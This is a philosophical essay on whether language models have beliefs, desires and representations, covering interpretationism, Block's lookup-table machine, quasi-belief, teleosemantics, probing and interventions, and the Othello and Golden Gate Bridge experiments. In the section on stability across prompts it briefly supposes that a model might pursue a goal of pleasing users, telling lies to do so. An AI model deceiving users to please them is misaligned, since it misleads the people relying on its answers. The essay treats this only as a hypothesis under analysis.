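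According to Dennett, any system that this strategy predicts reliably and in a wide range of cases is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", even if nothing like a sentence is stored inside it. But he thought people should take the intentional stance only when it gives them predictions they couldn't feasibly get otherwise, and should ascribe no more detail than those predictions need. A thermostat might count as a very simple believer, but since it can't tell rooms and temperatures from other things, it believes at most that *something* is too *something*, rather than that the room is too hot.

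### Patterns that nobody needs to notice

Dennett denied that belief is a convenient fiction, though this view can make it sound like one. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined Martians who can predict human beings by physics alone. A person hears a woman say on the telephone that her husband will be home within the hour, bringing his boss to dinner, and that he should pick up some wine. This person predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can predict the same thing, but only by tracking an astronomical number of particles. Dennett argued that Martians who never thought in terms of beliefs would be missing something real. The same prediction would still have come true if the husband had taken another road or gone to another shop.

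In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", he explained what it takes for a pattern to be real. Suppose a picture consists of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular black and white bars, a much shorter description will do. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, the description can be "regular bars, except for these nine dots". Ten bits are enough to give the position of each exception, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, so the exceptions cost

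$$9 \times 10 = 90 \text{ bits}$$

plus a few more to describe the bars. But if the colour of every dot is random, mentioning the bars will save nothing on average. Dennett held that there is a real pattern in some data if a description shorter than the full list exists, whether or not anybody ever finds it.

On this view, beliefs are patterns in what people and other systems do. Ascribing beliefs to the woman's husband leaves out nearly everything about his molecules and will sometimes lead to mistakes, just as the description "regular bars" gets nine of the dots wrong. But it captures a great deal briefly. Interpretationists can therefore say that beliefs are objective. Unlike a banknote's status as money, the pattern in the husband's behaviour would still exist if everyone stopped noticing it.

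It also means that actual interpreters can be wrong. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of an ancient animist who thought that an apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground. The animist found this explanation satisfying, but it was a bad one, so interpretationists don't have to say that the apple had a desire.

If actual interpreters don't set the standard, perhaps an ideal one does. She must have plenty of evidence and make no errors, but still need shortcuts. With unlimited computing power, she could predict everyone by physics, as the Martians do, and ascribing beliefs would never improve her predictions. On this view, belief is somewhat relative to the abilities of a kind of interpreter, much as whether a substance is poisonous depends on the species, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

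If a language model has beliefs only while we have no better way to predict its behavior, it could lose them simply because engineers got better at reading its weights. Lederman and Mahowald think this is unlikely, because detailed explanations of a network would help with everyday prediction about as much as neuroscience helps us predict whether a friend will want coffee. If Dennett's test is whether a shorter description of the behavior exists, the pattern would remain even if engineers had a better way to predict it.

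### What has to be interpretable

When people say that a chatbot is interpretable, they could be talking about a sentence, a conversation or the system's whole pattern of behaviour.

The Madrid sentence is interpretable, but no interpretationist would attribute beliefs to a tea towel just because that sentence was printed on it.

A conversation is interpretable if one side of it makes sense as the words of somebody with beliefs and desires. Producing such a conversation is not enough for having a mind. ELIZA, a 1960s program, used simple rules to turn what people typed into replies, often questions. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that it fooled someone for an hour. Explaining ELIZA as a sort of lookup table would still predict its behaviour better than explaining it as something with beliefs, including the mistakes it would make on other occasions. The person would therefore be wrong to say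 that the best explanation of the replies was that something with beliefs had written them.

Interpretationism concerns the whole pattern of a system's behavior, including what it *would* do in circumstances that haven't arisen. Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations of this pattern by whether they make accurate predictions, whether they do so in a wide range of independently specifiable circumstances, and whether the predictions are easy to work out. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to fall fails because nobody can tell when the apple will have that desire without waiting to see whether it falls.

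On this view, language models have a fair claim to having beliefs. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks what else is likely to be true of Lu. The model may reply that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. An explanation in terms of training data and billions of weights would be correct but very hard to use. It is much easier to predict the reply by supposing that the model believes what it was told about Lu and has some general beliefs about such professors. If the model then invents a post for Lu at Harvard, ascribing to it the belief that Lu works there may help us predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu constantly contradicted each other, ascribing beliefs about Lu to it would not help us predict them. If this happened on every subject, an interpretationist would say that the model had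 no beliefs.

So even if interpretationism is true, agreement about the Madrid sentence doesn't show that the model believes anything, because the agreement is about one output and the theory requires a pattern across very many.

### A name that nobody had used

Lederman and Mahowald's strongest reason for ascribing attitudes to models is that bibliotechnism, the view that a model's words inherit their meaning from human text, can't easily explain names that the model makes up. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts using the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who became involved with the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, grew increasingly paranoid, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction.

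The name "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody had used that name for him before, so there was no earlier reference to inherit. In a variation, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before because they didn't exist.

Perhaps the reference comes from human intentions in some other way, such as through the people who rated the model's outputs during training. But Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without this training could do the task too. If the reference came from the user who typed the request, the name would refer to nobody when a random generator happened to send the model the same words, which seems wrong to them. They find an appeal to the reader more promising, but a simple version of it can't distinguish a sentence that someone wrote in the sand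 from an identical one made by the wind.

If models have intentions, we can explain how the names they invent refer. On a standard theory, a person introduces a name by intending to use it for someone, and a model could do the same. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that invented names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, as interpretationists understand them. They also have some sympathy for a bibliotechnist who denies that such names refer.

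Most of what the model produced about Marion Starlight also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and went to the guillotine on the same day, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. If the name refers to Robespierre in particular, something must have determined that. An intention could have, but a reader's correct guess of "Robespierre" doesn't show that there was one. The model might have generated sentences that suited several revolutionaries without anything in it singling one out. An experimenter could rerun the model many times from the middle of the text and ask each time who Marion Starlight was. If the answer was always Robespierre, that would be the kind of stable pattern interpretationists look for.

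### From full attribution to a single desire

Philosophers who accept that models have some beliefs disagree about how much else to ascribe to them. Cappelen and Dever ascribe the most. They infer that Claude has beliefs, intentions, knowledge and goals from the fact that it answers the question about Spain. They argue that whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that having intentions involves having goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans.

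They consider someone who agrees that Claude answered the question but denies that it knew the answer. They reply that teachers infer knowledge from correct answers all the time, and that if Claude didn't know the answer, its success would look like an unexplained fluke. A sceptic can explain the success by saying that Claude's developers trained it on text by people who did know. But this alone doesn't show that Claude lacks knowledge, because pupils also come to know things by getting answers from people who knew them.

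Cappelen and Dever hold that behaviour is strong evidence of mental states but doesn't constitute them, so they are not interpretationists. Part of their case is that people are extremely good at telling which things have minds. If pressed, Cappelen and Dever would put the success rate well over 99 per cent, since hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has a mind. But until recently, nearly everything that could hold a long conversation was a person, so success in ordinary cases can't show whether people detect minds or just fluent talk. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that people might only be detecting other human beings, and reply that readers ascribe minds to fictional creatures with very strange bodies. This suggests that people don't require a human body before ascribing a mind, but it doesn't show whether they are responding to minds or to fluency, because fictional creatures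 that talk usually have minds too.

Frankish ascribes much less, although he deliberately chooses a theory generous to models. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 a series of questions about where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered that he married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he wasn't in Rome that day, and that a woman called Sally who wanted to see where her favourite author was married should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. (On another trial it answered "Paris".) By the same standard, it had millions of other beliefs.

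Frankish thinks desires are different. The intentional stance requires ascribing the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs, and a language model has no needs that informing or advising anyone would serve. He compares it to a chess computer, which doesn't play for pleasure or prestige. The simplest desire to ascribe to the computer is a desire to play chess. He argues that a language model likewise has just one basic desire, to play what he calls the *chat game*. A player must give informative, truthful, relevant and clear replies. On this account, the model only makes moves in the game and doesn't assert anything or advise anyone.

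Frankish ascribes more desires to people than to chatbots because people's words are part of a much larger set of activities. This reason applies less to systems that do more than chat. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, language models connected to tools, which break a task into parts, edit files, run tests and change their approach when the tests fail. Assuming that such an agent wants the tests to pass would help someone predict what it will do next, but assuming that it wants to chat wouldn't. Frankish could still say that the agent is playing another game, whose rules its user has set.

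### Does anything stay fixed from one prompt to the next?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations, but they think that having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act. They reject the idea that text is too limited a medium for action, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously. Slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a goal by whatever means are available. Some of the evidence is ambiguous, such as an experiment they cite with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. One of OpenAI's older models made higher offers if it had already played the other role. This could be a sensible response to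 experience, or it could be another case of earlier text shifting a model's behaviour.

They suggest that each conversation might involve a different agent, so the agent that plays chess in one needn't share any goals with the agent that writes poetry in another. As an alternative, they suggest that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie all the different outputs, some of which would then be lies. But if any inconsistency counts as a lie told to please someone, saying that the model has this goal predicts no more than saying that an apple wants to fall. The ascription would have to predict which users get which answers.

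Coding agents strengthen the case that language models have goals, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these goals, that agents often keep no memory between sessions, and that several stages of training and instruction influence their behaviour in conflicting ways. They leave the question open and call for more research on how stable models are across prompts.

### Measuring a belief from sixteen answers

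Smolin and Wilder (2026) have since tested something close to this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether an observer who inferred a model's degree of belief from some of its answers could predict the others. They used nine models and three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each. In one, the model read a patient's details, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

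For each case, Smolin and Wilder put sixteen separate prompts to the model. Three of them asked how likely something was, for instance that the patient had the disease. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Some of the decisions were equivalent but worded differently. Suppose that a bet gains $r$ points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is $p$, the bet is worth taking on average when

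$$pr - (1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

So a bet that gains 4 points is worth taking when the probability is above 20 per cent. An instruction to screen the patient if the probability is at least 20 per cent should lead to the same choice, and so should a statement that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen answers in a case. For each yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

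$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \,\text{logit}(z), \quad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. This means that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely, with a tipping point at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. For example, if the tipping point is 20 per cent and $\beta_j$ is 3, a model whose degree of belief is 30 per cent will choose "yes" about 83 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, it will do so about 8 per cent of the time.

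They estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from one set of cases and made predictions about another. In each new case, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, or did the reverse. For the most capable models, they report concordance of 0.8 to 0.95, which roughly means that when two cases had different answers, the predictions put them in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. They were much less accurate for less capable models. Using two numbers for $z$, or more complicated curves, made almost no difference.

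Smolin and Wilder also fitted the method to two of the three subjects and two of the three ways of wording a decision, then tested it on the remaining subject and wording. Its predictions for the best models were still highly accurate. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to say "yes" when the decision was worded as a bet, but this effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they compared in detail. So the instability that worried Goldstein and Levinstein is smaller in capable models, at least for decisions like these.

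The results also bear on whether each conversation involves a different agent. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. This suggests ascribing some beliefs to the model in general and others to a particular conversation.

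For an interpretationist, this is much better evidence than readers' agreement, because it concerns many answers to different prompts and the predictions could easily have failed. But it covers only a small part of what believers do. Each test concerned one yes-or-no fact and one decision. The prompts also told the models to give their reasoning before answering, so a model may often have written down an estimate and then applied the rule in the prompt. A medical risk calculator that computed a probability and compared it with a threshold would fit the formula perfectly, and few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. But the calculator lacks range, since it can't also play Werewolf. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief.

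### A table of every conversation

In his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism", Ned Block described a machine that poses a problem for any theory on which the right behaviour is enough for a mind. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When she types again, it finds one that begins with everything said so far. The machine only looks up strings, so it has no thoughts about Madrid or anything else, but no conversation up to that length would reveal this.

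Nobody could build the machine. Suppose that conversations are only 100 tokens long, less than this paragraph, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The number of possible strings is

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

The programmers could leave out the nonsense, but if an average of ten tokens made sense at each point, $10^{100}$ conversations would remain, which is more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

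Cappelen and Dever think this largely answers the objection. Detectives who find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife don't become less confident of his guilt because they can imagine an innocent person in the same position. Since the table can't exist, no real chatbot could be one. A network of a trillion weights is far too small to store every conversation, so it must be exploiting regularities in them.

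But interpretationists make a claim about what belief consists in, so even an imaginary counterexample counts against them. Lederman and Mahowald's treatment of ELIZA doesn't help them answer Block's. ELIZA's rules predict its mistakes, but knowing that Block's machine is a table doesn't help anyone predict its next line unless she can consult the table. She would do much better by treating the machine as something that knows about Spain. So by Lederman and Mahowald's own standards, ascribing beliefs to the machine explains its behaviour well.

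The machine has nothing to print when a conversation reaches its 101st token, but this gives an interpretationist only a weak objection, because Block can imagine a longer table and people don't live forever either. A better response is that the beliefs that explain the machine's answers belong to its programmers. It names Madrid because they knew which city to write down, much as a recorded lecture makes sense because of what the lecturer thought. This seems right, but it gives up part of the theory, because it means that two systems could behave identically while only one had beliefs of its own. The difference would lie in how each came to behave that way or how it produces its answers. So the table's impossibility makes interpretability a better guide to real systems, but it doesn't save the claim that interpretability is all there is to having a mind.

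### Ascribing too much

A different objection concerns machines that do exist. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states far too freely. A robot vacuum cleaner behaves as if it wanted to find the dust in a flat, but DeVita thinks that explaining its behaviour by such a desire "isn't tracking reality". People who use words such as "believe" and "know" of language models are likely to import, without noticing, assumptions about the psychology and brains of living things.

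Dennett's restrictions answer part of this objection. If someone can predict the vacuum cleaner just as easily by knowing what it is for, there is no need to ascribe a desire to it. Interpretationists also mean less by "belief" than DeVita fears. As Lederman and Mahowald point out, many theories ascribe beliefs to spiders and fish, and few people worry that this makes these animals superintelligent. And DeVita can't assume without argument that a belief has to be the kind of state that brains have, because interpretationists deny this.

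DeVita proposes describing models in neutral terms instead. For example, a *K-state*, which is meant to resemble knowing, links a query to a store of information and then to a suitable output. This avoids the misleading words, but an online railway timetable also fits the description. Frankish's questions about Balzac were meant to show that the model was doing more than retrieving an entry, and if that difference matters, the neutral description needs a way to express it. DeVita's warning about language is still sensible, because a reader who learns that a model "believes" something may well picture more than a pattern in its answers.

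### Ascriptions that fit equally well

Another problem is that several sets of beliefs might explain a model's behaviour equally well, even if everyone agrees that it has beliefs. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which give different numbers for the same facts. Dennett accepted that two interpreters could ascribe somewhat different beliefs to the same person, each with good results, and that there might be no further fact about which was right.

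With language models, the choice could affect what the beliefs are about. Frankish considers the possibility that ChatGPT believed something about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv", namely that it was suitable for use in truthful replies, rather than something about Balzac. He suspects that the two ascriptions would lead to the same predictions. If so, he would treat them as two ways of saying the same thing.

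This is harder to accept than the comparison with temperature. A belief about a novelist and a belief about a string of words have different contents, and the question about the Madrid sentence was whether the model has a state about Madrid. If the two ascriptions are equivalent, there is no fact about whether the model's belief is about a city or a sentence. In that case, we could not use interpretationism to find out whether the model's words connect with the world.

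We might have a reason to choose between the two ascriptions if the system does more than chat. Suppose an agent has to get a user to the capital of Spain, and it compares trains, notices a strike and books a flight to Madrid. We could probably still describe all its beliefs as being about suitable strings, but that description would need a separate clause for every tool. Ascribing a belief about Madrid is simpler and covers all of them. Dennett's preference for short descriptions would then favour the belief about the city, though this reason doesn't apply to a model that only answers questions.

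### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a way to use these ascriptions without first settling what belief is. A system has a *quasi-belief* that Madrid is the capital of Spain if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Quasi-desires work the same way. An interpretationist will say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Someone who thinks belief also requires consciousness or a certain kind of internal state can accept that the model has the quasi-belief but deny that it has the belief.

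In these terms, Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that capable models have quasi-beliefs about kidney patients and werewolves, but they leave open whether these are real beliefs. Chalmers also argues that the quasi-agent a user talks to is best understood as a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread, not as the abstract model or the hardware. This fits the finding that different lines of reasoning lead the same model to different estimates.

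DeVita objects that explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs are hollow and could miss rich states inside a model that are unlike anything in human psychology. But someone who ascribes quasi-beliefs can still look for such states. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, raises a better objection. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model doesn't feel like one of degree. Chalmers could reply that quasi-desires have to help predict behaviour in a wide range of cases, which ELIZA's would not. That requirement wouldn't rule out Block's machine, which would have the same quasi-beliefs as a person who gave the same answers. Anyone who thinks that the machine, unlike that person, has no beliefs needs to look at something other than behaviour.

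## What internal states would have to be like, and what has been found

*Representationalists* think that a person differs from Block's machine in having the right internal states. On their view, a system believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain only if something inside it represents Madrid as the capital and plays the right part in what the system does. They treat behaviour as only evidence, and sometimes poor evidence, of these internal states.

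In a language model, the natural candidates for states with mental content are activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Goldstein and Levinstein propose that some activations refer to objects in the world and can be true or false. Because this claim is about the numbers rather than the words the model produces, it needs an account of how a pattern of numbers could be about a city.

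### What could make a state about Madrid

Most attempts to explain representation in physical terms appeal to one or more of four relations.

| Theory | A state represents something if | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | it carries information about that thing | Activity that shows whether the text concerns Madrid |
| Causal | that thing reliably causes it, and it affects behaviour | A causal chain from the city, through people's writing, to activity that changes the output |
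| Structural | it belongs to a set of states whose relations mirror those among the things represented | States for cities that stand to each other roughly as the cities do, and that the model relies on |
| Teleosemantic | it has the function of carrying information about that thing | Training that favoured the state because it carried information about Madrid |

For Dretske, a state $s$ carries the information that $p$ only if $P(p \mid s) = 1$, given suitable background conditions. Others require only that $P(p \mid s) > P(p)$. On either definition, smoke can carry information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire for anything until a creature uses it, for instance by running away. So most theories of representation also require the system to use the information.

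Neither information nor use explains how a state could be wrong. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents *fly or bee*, and the frog never makes a mistake. Teleosemantics avoids this by appealing to history. If the state helped the frog's ancestors survive because it carried information about flies, then its function is to carry that information, and a frog that snaps at a bee has misrepresented it. Any theory of belief needs some way to account for error, since people can have false beliefs, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain.

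There is some evidence that language models meet the structural condition. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which Liétard and colleagues used several models' internal states to predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models. In another experiment, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for a few colours, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and it gave roughly the right codes for other colours. They also drew small grids in text characters and labelled some of the directions. GPT-3 correctly labelled others, even when they rotated the grids.

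However, the relations among north, east, south and west stay the same after a quarter turn, so structure alone can't determine which state stands for north. Structural correspondences are also easy to find if any way of matching things up is allowed, as Searle's wall example shows. Millière and Buckner therefore require the system's success to depend on the correspondence.

### Can training give a state a function?

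In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière think vectors raise the same problem, because vectors too might relate only to each other. People sometimes call a word "grounded" when it is linked to sensory images, other words or a store of knowledge. But these links connect representations only with each other, so Coelho Mollo and Millière focus on *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about.

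Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that senses don't automatically provide this connection. Suppose millions of people have an implant from birth that records everything they see, hear and do, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "dog" to the sight and sound of dogs in great detail. But, like a language model, it would have learned only to continue sequences produced by other creatures' lives. It would have more information about the world than a language model, but no more direct access to it. They conclude that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

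Instead, they propose two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have favoured the state because it carried that information. Text can supply the information, since people who live in the world wrote it. This kind of selection is harder to find, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting words. Their main argument therefore concerns posttraining.

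Suppose people rate "Madrid" above "Barcelona" as an answer to the question about Spain, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. If an internal state carries information about which city is the capital, and that information helps produce the preferred answer, the adjustments will tend to preserve or strengthen that state. Over many questions, states survive because they carry information about how things are. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this gives them the function of carrying it. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, just as a frog's fly detector can misfire and still have the function of detecting flies.

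In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise the argument and add, more tentatively, that pretraining alone might sometimes be enough. They find this most plausible for games with strict rules, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move.

Something can acquire a new function while hardly changing. Feathers that first kept animals warm, for example, could later acquire the function of helping them fly. Posttraining could similarly turn states about words into states about cities without changing much else, though giving it such an important role may seem odd because base models already produce fluent text full of facts.

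A related worry is that the functions of a model's internal states seem to make no difference to what it can do. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether models could be just as successful without referential grounding. An exact duplicate of a trained model, formed by accident, would give the same answers, but by Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard its states would not be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that history explains why the trained model has such useful states, whereas the duplicate has them by luck. That seems right, but it means no experiment on a model's current activity can show that its states have the function teleosemantics requires.

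Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that posttraining connects the model to the world only through its human raters. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone believes, but if most raters wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will reward the answer "Sydney". Posttraining may therefore give the model's internal states the function of tracking what raters will approve of.

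A pupil whose teacher marks her answers is in much the same position, and her beliefs can still be about Australia. Cojocariu would point out that a child who learns the word "cat" has already met cats, so she attaches the word to a connection she already has with them. A model trained only on text has no such connection. But most pupils haven't been to Australia either, so the objection must be that a learner needs direct contact with *some* things. It is unclear why contact with cats, for example, would help a learner think about Canberra and not only about cats.

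The objection also has less force against models that control robots. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because those states help to choose actions that change the world in a particular way, such as picking up a cup. A rater's beliefs don't affect whether the robot has picked up the cup.

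*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects the appeal to training history. It argues that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions come from what people design, deploy or use them to do. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering factual questions is its function, even if its developers trained it only to predict words. The function of an internal part is whatever it does that helps the system perform its function, even if nobody knows the part exists. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form structures that resist cracking. According to the paper, forming these structures was the minerals' function even though the Romans knew nothing about the structures.

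This avoids the puzzle about how predicting words could produce states about the world, and it suits engineers, who want to know whether a part is doing its job now. But it makes the content of a model's states depend on people's purposes, as the content of the drinks machine's state did when someone shipped it to Panama. If a novelist used the same chatbot to invent plausible falsehoods about Spain, the same activity could have a different function and perhaps a different content. Such content would be derived, so someone who wanted to show that a model has beliefs in its own right would need to find another source of content.

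### Reading internal activity and changing it

Researchers can test whether an internal state carries information and whether the model uses that information, whatever gives the state its content. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. A model that reads "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Some of the model's activity may represent the subject as plural.

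To find out, researchers run the model on many sentences and record its activations at a certain layer. They label each sentence "singular" or "plural" and train a separate classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the activations. A simple probe calculates

$$P(\text{plural} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the vector of activations. Training the probe means finding the vector $w$ and the number $b$ that give the best predictions. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

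A successful probe is weak evidence that the model represents anything. A model's activations might carry information that has no effect on what the model does next, just as the mud on a lorry can show where it has been without affecting where it goes. A powerful probe could also compute much of the label itself. If the activations preserved only the original words, a probe that had learned some grammar could still produce the right label.

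Researchers therefore also *intervene*, which means that they change the activity and see whether behaviour changes as expected. If $w$ has length 1, one simple way is to replace $h$ with

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

This removes any variation along the direction the probe relied on and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Since $w \cdot h' = 0$, the probe gives the same answer for every sentence. The researchers then run the remaining layers on $h'$. If the model stops matching verbs to subjects, it was probably using the erased information. Lasri and colleagues found in 2022 that erasing information about grammatical number impaired subject-verb agreement.

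Millière and Buckner also describe a way to investigate mistakes. Suppose the subject is singular but the model predicts a plural verb. If the probe classifies the activity as plural, and shifting the activity towards singular corrects the verb, then the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject as plural. Evidence of misrepresentation matters because a state that merely causes behaviour can't be incorrect. But the test assumes that the state is *supposed* to track the subject's number, which an experiment can't establish.

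### The Othello model

In experiments from 2022 and 2023, Li and colleagues used the board game Othello to test whether a model trained on text could represent something other than text. They trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

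In Othello, players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc turns over any line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour. The game starts with a black disc on D5 and a white disc on E5. If Black opens with F5, the disc on E5 turns black, but the text contains only "F5". A system that keeps track of E5 must therefore have something beyond the text it has read.

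Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, or about one square per board. This is impressive because, halfway through a game, guessing that every square is blank would get about half the board wrong, although the same guess would get 59 of the 64 squares right after the first move.

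Goldstein and Levinstein explain why the first probe result was not conclusive. The activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and calculated the board from that list. Later researchers found that linear probes could also read the board. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it could hardly calculate from a list of moves which discs had been flipped. Most of that calculation must have happened in the model.

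The interventions were more informative. The experimenters changed the activity that the probes read as the state of a particular square, then looked at which moves the model predicted. The example above shows what should happen if the model uses this activity to keep track of the board. After Black plays F5, White can play D6, F4 or F6. Suppose an experimenter changes the activity so that the probes read E5 as white again. On the altered board, F6 is illegal because E5 no longer holds a black disc for White to trap, but C5, E3 and G5 become legal.

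No sequence of legal moves leads to this altered board, so a model that had only memorised common sequences would have no particular basis for predicting these moves. According to Millière and Buckner, the model's predictions in the experiments changed to fit the altered boards. This is good evidence that the model used a record of the board that nobody had given it.

Research from 2024 suggests that the model tracked the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict. One such rule might be that E5 is black if the game began with F5. The model could still use such rules to build a record of the board and then consult it, though conflicts between them could lead it to represent a position that is impossible in the game. The model seems to have had something like this record, but there is no evidence that it used it to play out future moves and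 compare them.

### What researchers have found in models of ordinary language

Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, whereas ordinary text can be about almost anything. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) gather evidence from models trained on ordinary text. They distinguish representing a thing, such as Madrid, from representing a fact about it, and both from grasping a principle that connects many facts.

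Their main example of representing a thing comes from Anthropic, where Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to express each pattern of activity as a combination of a few items from a large set. Each item, called a *feature*, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers found millions of features, including one that was active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge, even descriptions that didn't name it, such as "the coloured bridge in SF". The same feature was active for text about the bridge in other languages and for photographs of it.

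A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would respond to all of these too. So Templeton and colleagues checked when the feature was most active, and found that it reached its highest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge. They then turned the feature up artificially, and the model brought every conversation round to the bridge. When asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories, it named the Golden Gate Bridge.

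Few readers of a sentence about the bridge would have guessed that one direction in the network connected it with photographs and with text in other languages. This connection is some evidence that the model doesn't handle each phrase separately. However, the experimenters pushed the feature far beyond its usual level, so their result shows that the feature can affect the output, but not exactly what it does in an ordinary conversation. Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge doubts about sparse autoencoders, which sometimes split one feature into several or pick up statistical accidents.

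Even if the feature does represent the bridge, it would be a concept of the bridge, which can't be true or false the way the belief that the bridge is in San Francisco can. To represent a fact, a model has to combine concepts in the right way. If "Madrid", "Lisbon", "Spain" and "Portugal" are all active at once, something has to record which capital goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt found a possible mechanism in 2023. Millière and Buckner report that, on certain tasks, language models mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together by adding the same kind of tag to the vectors for both.

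Beckmann and Queloz say that a model represents a fact if it has an internal link between the concepts, such as Michael Jordan and *basketball player*, rather than merely finding a certain string of words probable. An experimenter could test this for Madrid by adapting the method of the Othello experiments. She would look for the activity that links Madrid with being the capital of Spain, change it to favour Barcelona, and ask the model many different questions. If the model merely produced the sentence "Barcelona is the capital of Spain", she would have found something that affects a string of words. If it also said that ambassadors to Spain are posted to Barcelona, that the Spanish parliament is there, and that a traveller from Madrid to the capital should go east, the state she changed would be doing much more of what a belief does.

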